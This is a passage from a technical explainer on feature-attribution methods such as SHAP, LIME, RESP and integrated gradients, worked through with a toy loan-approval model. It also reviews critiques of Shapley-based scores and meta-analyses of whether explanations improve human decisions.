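| Cuts it to a tenth | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With halved weights, the exact coefficients are 5/9, 2/9 and 2/9. As the weighting becomes tighter, all three shrink towards zero, because no single change would get Ana a loan, so the model's output is flat in her immediate neighbourhood. Income's coefficient also falls from three times that of each other feature to about twice.

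A very small σ would therefore make it seem that no feature matters much, while a large σ produces scores that describe applicants quite unlike Ana. Ribeiro and colleagues chose their weighting by rule of thumb, and their method gives the bank no way to determine which σ is right.

### Responsibility scores

If k is the smallest number of other features that must change before a feature can flip the outcome, its responsibility score is

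responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

A feature that can flip the outcome by itself scores 1. If it needs one other change, it scores 1/2, and if it needs two, it scores 1/3. A feature that can't flip the outcome in any combination scores 0. The other changes must leave the outcome as it was, so that changing the feature itself is what flips it.

Each of Ana's features needs one other change, so k is 1 and all three score 1/2, whereas SHAP ranks her income first.

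The tie occurs because the score depends only on the size of the smallest set of changes, not on how many such sets there are. Income can be combined with either of the other two features, but each of them can be combined only with income. Bertossi gives a similar example from databases, in which six links form three routes between two points. All six links get a responsibility of 1/3, even though one of them is a direct route by itself. He calls this result possibly counterintuitive, and it was one motive for considering other scores.

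### RESP for features with many values

The simple score can mislead when a feature has more than two values, as most features in a loan application do, because only one unusual value may flip the outcome. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (Bertossi, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, a customer whose loan application is rejected. The bank finds one earlier customer who got the loan and was identical to Alice except for being born in Luxembourg. Birthplace can flip the outcome, so it would score 1, but it's a poor explanation if almost every other birthplace would have led to a rejection.

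The RESP score averages over a feature's possible values. To score one feature of a rejected application, the bank redraws that feature from the population, keeps everything else the same, and calculates how often the rejection becomes an approval. If that never happens, the bank tries changing one other feature first, then two, and so on until some value of the original feature changes the decision. It then divides the share of approvals by 1 + k, where k is the number of other features changed. If several sets of k changes work, it uses the one that gives the highest score.

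For Ana, each feature needs one other change. After that change, redrawing the feature gives the favourable value half the time, so each feature scores 1/2 divided by 2, or 1/4. The features still tie, but only because their favourable values are equally common. If 80% of applicants had a stable income and 10% had a guarantor, and the features were independent, her income would score 0.40 and her lack of a guarantor 0.05.

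This is reasonable if the score is meant to show how Ana differs from typical applicants. It is less helpful if she wants to know what to do, because finding a guarantor may be easy for her even if few applicants have one.

### Comparing RESP, SHAP and a lender-style explanation

Bertossi and colleagues compared the scores on credit data from a public challenge run by FICO, the American credit-scoring company. The data had 10,459 records with 23 features, such as the number of months since the last credit inquiry. The researchers trained a model with two layers of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting probabilities. The model classified 1,020 of the test cases as high-risk, and they explained each one in three ways.

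The third explanation, called the FICO explanation, uses the model's internal numbers, whereas RESP and SHAP use only its outputs. The model sorts the features into ten groups and scores each group. The explanation lists up to two features from each of the two groups that added most to the risk.

The researchers compared the top four features from each method. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. Two lists of four features have an overlap of 0.14 if they share one feature and 0.33 if they share two.

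| Methods compared | Average overlap of top four features |
|---|---|
| FICO and RESP | 0.276 |
| RESP and SHAP | 0.263 |
| FICO and SHAP | 0.213 |

Any two methods typically agreed on only one or two features out of four. A US lender that lists four reasons in its notices could therefore change half or more of them by switching methods.

RESP and the FICO explanation disagree partly because the FICO explanation uses only the applicant's current values, so it can't show how much better another value would have been. An outside estimate of the applicant's risk was the second most common top feature under RESP but never came first in the FICO explanation. In one case, raising this estimate from 61 to 81 would have changed the outcome, while changing either of the FICO explanation's top two features would not.

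This study is weak evidence for Bertossi and colleagues' suggestion that RESP's explanations are similar to or better than the others in quality. RESP was their own proposal, and it gave no explanation for 101 cases because they allowed at most one other change. They also count the greater variety of its top features in RESP's favour, but varied reasons aren't necessarily correct. Agreement with the FICO explanation doesn't show correctness either, especially as they had to rebuild the model from an incomplete description.

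The comparison also involves two differences at once, in the score and in the distribution of the data. The researchers drew each feature independently for RESP, according to how common its values were, but used only the records that occurred in the data for SHAP. They did this because exact SHAP was too hard to compute with independent features, and RESP hardly works with actual records because the data rarely contain two people who differ in just one feature.

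The choice affected the results. The number of months since the last inquiry ranked first most often under both RESP and the FICO explanation, but never under SHAP. Fixing this feature alone barely changed the average outcome, and once the researchers had fixed several others as well, too few matching records remained for it to make a difference. They regard its low SHAP score as an artefact of using only actual records, so the study can't show how much RESP and SHAP would disagree on the same population.

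### Gradients

Gradient methods need a model whose output changes smoothly, such as a neural network that gives a probability of repayment. A saliency map scores each feature by the size of its gradient. This takes very little compute, because a single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all features.

A gradient describes the model only at one point, which can hide a feature's importance. Suppose a lender's score rises with income up to 1 unit and then stays level, so that f(x) = min(x, 1). An applicant with an income of 2 gets the full score of 1. A little more or less income would not change the score, so the gradient is 0 and the saliency method assigns income an importance of 0, even though the whole score comes from income.

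Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this function to argue for a different method, integrated gradients. It starts from a baseline, which is an input that stands for the absence of any features, and moves in a straight line to the actual input. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

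IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

Here x is the actual input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the income example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 1/2 and the distance from baseline to input is 2, so income's score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the whole rise in the output from 0 to 1.

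The scores always add up this way, as SHAP scores do. Sundararajan and colleagues also want any two networks that give the same output for every input to get the same scores, even if the networks work differently inside. Gradients meet this condition, but the researchers argue that layer-wise relevance propagation and a similar method called DeepLIFT don't.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when they use the same baseline. One example is a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an actual input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one along the whole path from the baseline to the actual input and so determines the output. Shapley gives each input 1/2, because raising either one alone from 0 leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues say preferring one answer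 to the other seems somewhat subjective.

The baseline matters at least as much. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input a score of 1/2. From (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. Researchers often use a black image as the baseline for images, so a black pixel always scores zero, even when the darkness is what the classifier recognizes.

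### Why exact SHAP scores are hard to compute

The Shapley formula requires v(S) for every set of features. Ana's three features form 8 sets, 20 features form about a million, and 30 form about a billion. Each v(S) is also an average over many runs of the model. Sarpong and Commey estimate that exact calculation is practical only up to about 20 features if the method can't use the model's structure.

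A cleverer method might avoid going through all the sets, but there is a proof that this can't work for every model unless a famous class of counting problems is also easy. The argument uses the fact that the scores add up. If the features are yes-or-no and all combinations are equally common, then

number of approved combinations = 2ⁿ × (applicant's output − sum of SHAP scores)

For Ana, this is 8 × (0 + 3/8) = 3, the number of combinations the bank approves. A fast way to compute SHAP scores would therefore also give a fast way to count the inputs a model accepts. Computer scientists call such counting problems #P-hard and know of no fast general method for solving them.

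The problem is hard even for simple-looking rules that the bank can read. Bertossi and colleagues proved this for rules that join conditions with "and", where each condition is an "or" of two features. In Bertossi's example, "(A or B) and (B or C)", it is easy to count the five of eight combinations that pass, but counting becomes hard with hundreds of such conditions. The bank's rule, "stable income and (clean record or guarantor)", nearly has this form, so publishing a rule wouldn't necessarily make its SHAP scores easy to compute.

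### Models with fast exact scores

Scores are easy to compute for linear models and scorecards because their features don't interact. Decision trees are also manageable, since each final branch depends only on the few features tested on the path to it. An algorithm called TreeSHAP uses this structure to compute exact scores. Sarpong and Commey say that for a model made of many trees, TreeSHAP's running time is proportional to the product of the number of trees, the number of final branches per tree, and the square of the depth. A thousand trees with 32 final branches each and a depth of 5 would need around 800,000 basic steps, whether the data had 20 features or 200.

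*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that exact scores are feasible to compute for groups of trees that predict a quantity, but not in general for those that return a class, such as random forests and XGBoost classifiers, even if the features are independent.

The difference comes from additivity. If the model's output is the sum of the trees' outputs, a bank can compute feature scores for each tree separately and add them up. If the trees vote and the model returns only "approve" or "reject", adding the trees' scores no longer gives the model's scores. Bertossi's 2023 survey lists random forests among the easy cases, which seems right for the share of trees voting for approval but not for the final decision. A bank can avoid the problem by explaining the vote share, but that doesn't explain the decision, which is what Ana wants to know about.

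Rewriting some logical rules makes it feasible to compute exact SHAP scores for them. Bertossi describes a class of rules for which this is feasible. In these rules, the parts of an "and" share no features, and no two parts of an "or" can be true at once. The bank's rule breaks the second condition, because an applicant can have both a clean record and a guarantor. The bank could fix this by writing "a stable income, and either a clean record or else no clean record but a guarantor". Decision trees convert to this form efficiently. Some neural networks with yes-or-no internal values also convert, but the conversion can take exponential time.

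Researchers are still finding new feasible cases. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) proves that exact scores are feasible for tensor trains, which store a huge table of outputs as a chain of small ones, provided that the reference population has the same form. Many processors can share the work, and decision trees can be converted into such chains. For tensor networks without this restriction, computing exact scores is #P-hard. The problem also remains hard for ordinary neural networks, and assuming independent features doesn't make exact scores feasible for every model, as *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) showed.

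### How software approximates the scores

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) divides the practical methods into those that work with any model and those that work only with a particular type. The simplest general method uses a random sample of feature orders instead of all of them. Its estimates are right on average, and halving the typical error takes about four times as many orders.

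Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, also works with any model. Like LIME, it fits a weighted linear model, but to the averages v(S) instead of the outputs for individual altered cases. The linear model must give the average output when no features are fixed and the applicant's output when all are. For Ana, the other six sets, which have one or two features each, get equal weight, and the fit gives scores of exactly −5/24, −2/24 and −2/24.

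Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to sets that contain almost none or almost all of the features. With ten features, a set of one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a set of five. LIME always gives more weight to cases closer to the original, so it generally doesn't produce Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee proved that fitting Kernel SHAP to every set gives the exact Shapley values, but software fits it to a sample of sets, so the result is an estimate.

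For neural networks, Deep SHAP passes contributions back through the layers and combines them, while GradientSHAP averages integrated gradients over many baselines from the data. Both are much faster than trying sets of features, but their results are generally approximate. According to *midr* (2025), the best-known SHAP software is the Python library shap.

LIME avoids exponential computation time by limiting how many altered cases it tries. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered cases to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining an image classifier's prediction took about ten minutes because each run of the network was slower.

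Faster approximations can be less accurate. On the FICO data, Bertossi and colleagues found that exact SHAP scores took an average of 19.8 seconds per case and Kernel SHAP took 0.78 seconds. But their lists of the top four features had an average overlap of only 0.44, and in 58% of cases they shared two features or fewer. The researchers attribute this to approximation. Some of the difference may instead come from the definition of v, since their exact method used only matching records while Kernel SHAP normally treats features as independent. A bank that switched methods to save time might therefore also change what its scores measure.

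## Do feature scores describe the model correctly?

Even an exact SHAP score can give a wrong impression of what the model did. The bank's model is small enough that we can compare the scores with the rule and see how this happens.

### Scores that depend on other applicants

Ana's SHAP scores in the previous section were based on the assumption that half of all applicants have a guarantor. If that share changed, her scores would change too, even if everything else stayed the same.

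| Applicants with a guarantor | Average approval rate | Income | Record | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.5% | −0.142 | −0.117 | −0.017 |
| 50% | 37.5% | −0.208 | −0.083 | −0.083 |
| 90% | 47.5% | −0.275 | −0.050 | −0.150 |

Ana's income is always the top reason, but the second reason depends on how many applicants have a guarantor. When 90% have one, lacking a guarantor makes Ana unusual, and her payment record hardly matters because almost everyone with a stable income gets the loan through their guarantor. When only 10% have one, most successful applicants rely on a clean payment record, so her lack of a clean record counts for more.

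A bank that lists two reasons in its notices and updates its reference population every year could give identical applicants different reasons in different years.

Some changes of reference population don't have this effect. If the bank compares Ana only with approved applicants, in the original mix, her scores are −5/9, −2/9 and −2/9, which are larger in magnitude than before but in the same proportions.

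Each of these sets of scores correctly describes how Ana's features move the model's average output for a particular group of people. But a score of −0.15 for the guarantor depends on both the model and that group, and readers can easily mistake it for a fact about the model alone. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report the reference population along with the scores. This would help an auditor more than Ana, who cannot know which group is the right one.

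### Features that go together

Correlated features cause a harder problem. Suppose a simpler model receives each applicant's postcode but ignores it, and approves all applicants with a stable income and only those. Half the applicants have a stable income and live in the north of the city. The other half don't have one and live in the south. The model rejects an applicant from the south who doesn't have a stable income.

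| Version of SHAP | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | −1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | −1/4 | −1/4 |

*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes interventional SHAP as breaking the dependencies between features and conditional SHAP as allowing them to have an effect. Interventional SHAP therefore attributes none of her rejection to her postcode, while conditional SHAP attributes half of it, because knowing only that she lives in the south is enough to predict the rejection.

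The interventional scores look better here because the model ignores the postcode, but to compute them, the bank has to run the model on southerners with stable incomes, who don't exist. The model's outputs for impossible applicants can be nearly arbitrary, because the training data didn't constrain them. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves an extreme version of this for a simple class of models with two features that always have the same value. Changing these models' outputs only for cases that never occur can change an applicant's interventional scores without changing the prediction for any real applicant.

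*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general, and that the choice depends on whether the scores should be true to the model or to the data. A medical researcher who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease might reasonably choose the conditional version. For a rejected borrower, the interventional version seems better. A US lender's reasons must describe factors it actually considered, and a lender that listed the postcode in this example would be naming a factor its model ignored.

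Kumar and colleagues argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that applying the Shapley value to features introduces mathematical properties that people may not expect an explanation to have. They also compare the scores with established accounts of what people want from explanations and find that the scores fall short. They conclude that Shapley-based scores don't serve their purpose in general, and that people should use them only in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation. Scorecards are probably one such setting, because each feature's score is the applicant's points for that feature minus the average.

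### Ben's guarantor

Ben has only a guarantor, and his lack of a stable income guarantees a rejection whatever else is in his file. In the original population, his SHAP scores are:

- income: −10/24
- record: −1/24
- guarantor: +2/24

Two features that could not have affected the decision get nonzero scores. The guarantor gets a positive score because having one raises the average approval rate from 3/8 to 1/2 when the bank doesn't know Ben's income. The dummy axiom allows this because the guarantor adds to the value of some groups of features.

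Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva base a general objection to SHAP on this. They call a set of features sufficient if the applicant's values for those features guarantee the outcome, whatever the other values are. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set from which nothing can be dropped without losing that guarantee. Ben has one such set, which contains only his income, so his record and guarantor are irrelevant. Ana has two such sets. One contains only her income and the other contains her record and her missing guarantor, so all three of her features are relevant.

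*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes models in which exact Shapley values are misleading in four ways. An irrelevant feature can get a nonzero score, as Ben's guarantor does, and it can outrank a relevant feature. A relevant feature can get a score of zero, even while an irrelevant one gets a nonzero score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of features, there are yes-or-no models whose Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

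*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an example with two features, here called A and B. The model predicts a number, and the case to explain has A = 1 and B = 1.

| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Once A is 1, the output is 1 and B makes no difference. Yet A's SHAP score is 0 and B's is 1/4. The average output is 3/4. Fixing A first raises it to 1, a gain of 1/4. Fixing B first raises it to 5/4, and fixing A after that lowers it to 1, a loss of 1/4. A's gain and loss average to 0. Fixing B adds 1/2 when B comes first and nothing when it comes second, an average of 1/4.

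*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that Shapley values for explainability, and any tools based on them, are "fundamentally flawed". It suggests that the formula fails because it counts every set of features, including sets that should play no part in an explanation.

The proofs show that such failures exist, but not how often they happen. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves it to future research to find out which functions have these problems. Ben's case is mild because his income still gets by far the largest score, but it could be worse in a different population. If only 10% of applicants had a clean record and 10% had a guarantor, with the features still independent, his scores would be −0.290 for income, −0.015 for his record and +0.210 for his guarantor. The guarantor, which could not have changed the decision, would look almost three-quarters as important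 as the income that determined it.

### Corrected scores, and a defence of the old ones

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva blame the value function v, which in SHAP is an average output, rather than Shapley's formula. They propose replacing it with one that is 1 if a set of features is sufficient for the outcome and 0 if it isn't. If features are fixed one at a time, a feature's score is then the share of possible orders in which the outcome becomes guaranteed when that feature is fixed, so irrelevant features always get zero.

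| Applicant and score | Income | Record | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, SHAP | −10/24 | −1/24 | +2/24 |
| Ben, corrected | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana, SHAP | −5/24 | −2/24 | −2/24 |
| Ana, corrected | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Whether a set is sufficient depends on which combinations are possible, not on how common they are, so Ana's corrected scores are also the same whether 10% or 90% of applicants have a guarantor.

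The corrected scores have a disadvantage for larger models. If a set of features leads to rejection in all but one of a million combinations, it isn't sufficient, so it counts for no more than a set that gives no information about the outcome. The corrected scores are also harder to compute. Létoffé and his co-authors prove that computing them is NP-hard, even for some types of model whose ordinary SHAP scores are easy to compute. No fast general method is known for NP-hard problems.

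They also tried a simpler repair, which keeps the SHAP software but replaces the model's output with a yes or no for whether it matches the output in the case being explained. They tested it on six small decision trees, which aren't typical because they came from earlier critiques of SHAP. The standard software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and the modified version never did. But the repair doesn't help with a model whose only outputs are yes and no. It would reverse the signs of Ben's scores and leave their sizes unchanged.

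In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) made the full correction practical by estimating it from samples. Their tool treats a set of features as sufficient if every sampled case with similar values for those features had the same outcome. They compared its rankings with SHAP's on ten tables of data and a collection of handwritten digits, focusing on the top five features, and found essentially no correlation. This comparison can't show which ranking is right. They acknowledge that their explanations are accurate about the sample but may not fully match the model.

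*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, by Biradar, Izza and colleagues, proposes three other ways to combine the same sufficient sets into scores. The first counts the minimal sufficient sets that contain a feature, the second gives smaller sets more weight in that count, and the third uses only the smallest of these sets. All three give Ben's income 1 and his other features 0. For Ana, the first gives every feature 1, while the other two give her income 1 and the rest 1/2. Scores can therefore agree that irrelevant features should get zero and still differ on the relevant ones.

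Shapley's uniqueness proof can't settle this either, because it leaves the choice of v open. Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025), in *Shapley Revisited*, make a similar point about databases. They translate Shapley's four axioms into statements about which records are responsible for a query's answer, find only two of them clearly desirable, and call one nonsensical.

The best defence of SHAP is that it measures something different from scores based on voting power. Those scores measure how likely a feature is to be critical to the outcome, while SHAP measures contributions starting from the model's average output. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction and attributes SHAP's failures to it. A defender could accept the distinction and reply that SHAP is meant to measure contributions relative to the average.

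Ben's case gives this defence some support. His corrected scores are 1, 0 and 0, so he might think his guarantor doesn't matter. If he then found a steady job but gave up his guarantor, the bank would reject him again, because he has no clean record. He can at least see from SHAP's small positive score that the guarantor counts in his favour.

The defence works less well for the example with A and B. A's effects on the average do cancel out, but few people who see a score of zero would guess that A fixed the output by itself. A bank that shows SHAP scores to customers should at least avoid saying that the scores measure what decided the case.

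### When methods disagree

If two methods rank the features differently for the same prediction, people need a way to choose between them. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

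Almost all the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed thought that scores from different methods weren't comparable, so they looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each score was positive or negative. The researchers turned these criteria into measures of agreement and applied them to six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients and three other gradient methods. They used data on criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

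For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, which has seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on the loan data, which has 20 features. On news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on both the word and its position for fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words.

On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when they scored large patches of an image, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of slightly altered copies of an image, had a correlation of only 0.001 when they scored individual pixels. Disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, so the methods seem least consistent on the models where people need them most.

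Krishna and colleagues then showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses about how they resolve such conflicts, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

The methods measure different things, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. A bank that describes its listed reasons as the most important features therefore needs to say by what measure. Disagreement also makes it easier for a company to pick the explanation it likes best, and researchers have shown that a dishonest company can manipulate many kinds of local explanation, including feature scores.

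*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanation methods one of the goals when training a model. A bank using such a model might have fewer conflicting scores to explain. But two methods can agree and both be misleading, so more agreement is evidence of more correct scores only if something else shows that the methods are right.

### Tests with a known answer

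Researchers can check scores more directly if they build the data themselves and know which features matter. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) did this with three artificial tasks, each with 5,000 cases and 20 features, of which only five or six affected the correct answer. Katakam trained neural networks on the tasks and compared five scoring methods, including a new one, AGOP-IxG, which filters out directions in which the model's gradients vary little.

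| Task | Method | Rank correlation with true scores | Share of score on irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.64 | 16% |
| | LIME | 0.70 | 17% |
| | AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 7% |
| Nonlinear | SHAP | 0.51 | 41% |
| | LIME | 0.36 | 62% |
| | AGOP-IxG | 0.52 | 24% |
| Interacting features | SHAP | 0.47 | 50% |
| | LIME | 0.23 | 63% |
| | AGOP-IxG | 0.53 | 40% |

A method that gave every feature the same score would put 70% or 75% of the total on irrelevant features. All three methods did better than this, but LIME only narrowly on the harder tasks. LIME's decline is understandable, since it fits a linear model and only the first task is linear. SHAP's result on the third task is more worrying, because it gave half of the total to features unrelated to the right answer.

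These figures probably make SHAP and LIME look worse than they are. The true scores come from the formula that generated the data, not from the trained network. On the two harder tasks, the networks got every training case right even though Katakam had added random errors to the labels, so they must have memorized some noise. A network that memorizes noise may use irrelevant features, and a faithful score would have to reflect that. For the harder tasks, Katakam also defined the true scores as the gradient multiplied by the feature's value, which is close to how AGOP-IxG works and quite different from what SHAP measures.

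Real data rarely come with true scores to compare against, so researchers test explanation methods indirectly. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced checks that randomize the model or the training data. If a method's scores stay the same after randomization, they can't be describing what the model learned. A method can pass these checks and still give wrong scores, since the checks test only whether the scores change with the model.

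ROAR, a test from 2019, removes the features that a method ranks highest, retrains the model and measures how far its accuracy falls. A better ranking should make accuracy fall faster. Katakam ran this test on real data about incomes and credit card defaults and found almost no difference between the five methods. But ROAR tests a ranking for the whole model, so it can't show whether the scores for one applicant are right.

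### What can someone conclude from a score?

People often use a score to guess how the model would respond to a change. They assume that if income has a positive score, more income would help, and that if a feature has a score of zero, changing it would make no difference. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022, later published in PNAS) proves that neither conclusion follows in general.

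Their theorem covers scoring methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness, also called efficiency, means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

The theorem also needs two assumptions about the situation:

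1. The feature can take a continuous range of values around the applicant's own value, and some of the reference population lies outside the range that the question is about.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough. For any behaviour that someone wants to test for within that range, it must include every model that behaves this way there and continues outside it in two linear pieces.

Neural networks of moderate size usually meet the second assumption. The bank's model doesn't meet the first, because its features are all yes or no, but a model that uses income in dollars could.

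Now take any two behaviours, such as "the output rises with income near this applicant" and "it falls". A test looks only at the scores and decides between them. Its specificity is the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that it correctly sticks with the first. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models with the second behaviour, that it correctly picks the second. Under the assumptions above, every such test has

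specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already achieves this, with 0.5 for each. No way of reading the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

Suppose a model uses only income to score applicants. Its average output is 0.4, and it outputs 0.5 for an applicant who earns $30,000. By completeness, her income score must be 0.1, the difference between the two. At $33,000, one such model could output 0.6 and another 0.4. Both can have the same average, because their outputs at very different incomes can offset this gap. Her score is 0.1 in both models, so she can't tell from it whether a raise would help her.

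The theorem applies to methods that have both properties, and it limits what people can conclude from their scores. Sarpong and Commey misread it as proof that no method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once.

It is also a worst-case result, so scores might still usually be a good guide. Bilodeau and colleagues examined this too. For one very simple family of models, they prove that the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the model's response in between a quarter and half of cases. They also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and tested how well the scores predicted the output's response when one feature changed by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well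 on the images.

This is strong evidence against using SHAP to advise applicants on what to change, although it doesn't show that SHAP fails at describing a comparison with the average. Bilodeau and colleagues also point out that scores work for linear models and that gradients correctly describe changes that are small enough. For other questions, a bank can run the model many times on altered inputs and look at the results. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to tell with over 90% reliability whether a model reacts to small changes in ten features, provided that its output can't change too abruptly. That is a lot of runs for one question, but many banks could do it.

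Günther and colleagues ask a more basic question, whether people can learn anything about the model's other predictions from an explanation. Suppose Ana knows what type of model the bank uses and the decision in her case. Some models of that type would have produced that decision. An explanation is informative if it narrows down how those models could treat a random sample of other applicants. This is a weak requirement, since ruling out a few possibilities is enough.

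They prove that interventional SHAP scores fail even this test for decision trees of unlimited depth, if the features have continuous values. Ana's scores depend only on the average output and on the outputs for people who share at least one exact value with her, such as an income that matches to the last cent. A deep enough tree can treat those people separately from everyone else, so her scores could stay the same whatever the tree predicts for a sample of other people. If tree depth is limited, SHAP becomes informative.

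The researchers suspect that useful explanations of this kind are available for every case only if the model is already simple, and they describe their results as one version of that idea. Counterfactual explanations also fail for trees of unlimited depth if they aren't guaranteed to show the smallest change that would alter the model's output.

A bank usually knows how deep its trees are, so the result for unlimited depth may be too pessimistic. Günther and colleagues suggest giving people extra information with the explanation, such as how stable the model's output is. They also found that a rule without exceptions is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, because it fixes the decision for everyone it covers. For example, the bank rejects every applicant without a stable income, a rule that covers both Ana and Ben.

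## Do people decide better when they see feature scores?

In dozens of experiments, people who got an AI's advice decided only slightly better, on average, when they also saw an explanation of it. Correct feature scores don't necessarily lead to better decisions, and imperfect ones can still help, for example by making a loan officer recheck an entry she had skimmed.

### Advice with an explanation, or advice alone

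Suppose the bank's loan officers judge 60% of applicants correctly on their own, 68% when they see the model's recommendation, and 69% when they see feature scores as well. An experiment that compared officers who see both with officers who see neither would find a gain of nine percentage points, but eight of those come from the recommendation. To measure what the scores add, researchers have to compare people who see both with people who see only the recommendation.

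Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared people who made decisions without AI, with an AI's predictions, and with both predictions and explanations. The predictions tended to help people, but adding explanations brought no further improvement.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pools the results of 27 articles. It compares XAI-based decision support with unaided decisions (4,589 participants) and with AI advice alone (7,706 participants). In every study, participants chose between set answers, and the outcome was the share they got right. The pooled effects are in standard deviations, which measure how much individual participants' results vary.

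AI advice with an explanation improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), and by 0.09 compared with AI advice alone (0.01 to 0.16). In one experiment on loan decisions, participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. In a group like that, an improvement of 0.52 would mean about six more correct decisions in a hundred, and 0.09 would mean about one more.

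| Studies of explanations against AI advice alone | Extra gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| All except those at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Feature scores | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Even the gain of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated how likely each study's design or reporting was to distort its results, for example because the researchers didn't explain how they assigned people to groups. The gain was 0.05 in studies at low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. The gain in low-risk studies is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only four of the 33 studies were at high risk, but without them the overall gain is also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

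The differences between the three types of explanation in the table are well within what chance could produce. Feature scores have the best result and the only interval entirely above zero, but the intervals for the other two types are wide. A bank therefore can't conclude from these results that its loan officers would do better with feature scores than with counterfactuals.

Haag concludes that the effect depends heavily on the task and how people receive the explanation. The data only partly support this, because most of the variation came from five of the 68 comparisons. Without those five, the average gain was 0.10. Removing the most unusual results always makes the rest look more consistent, but most experiments seem to have found roughly the same small gain, while a few found something quite different.

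The meta-analysis covers only accuracy, so explanations could still save time or help people learn over months. It also excludes experiments in which people predict what the model will do, such as Baer and colleagues' experiment with highlighted charts.

### Earlier and broader meta-analyses

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), which covered only nine articles, found that AI advice with explanations improved people's performance, but found no effect of explanations compared with AI predictions alone. According to Haag, its estimate of the extra gain from explanations was similarly small but not statistically significant, so the two analyses agree more than their conclusions suggest. They also share some studies, so they aren't independent evidence.

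Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analyzed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments on AI assistance in general. People with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, report that about half of the studies provided explanations and that this didn't significantly improve decisions.

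An update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers 1,955 effect sizes and finds much the same pattern. People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 cases where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI help did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35, compared with 0.23 in 2024.

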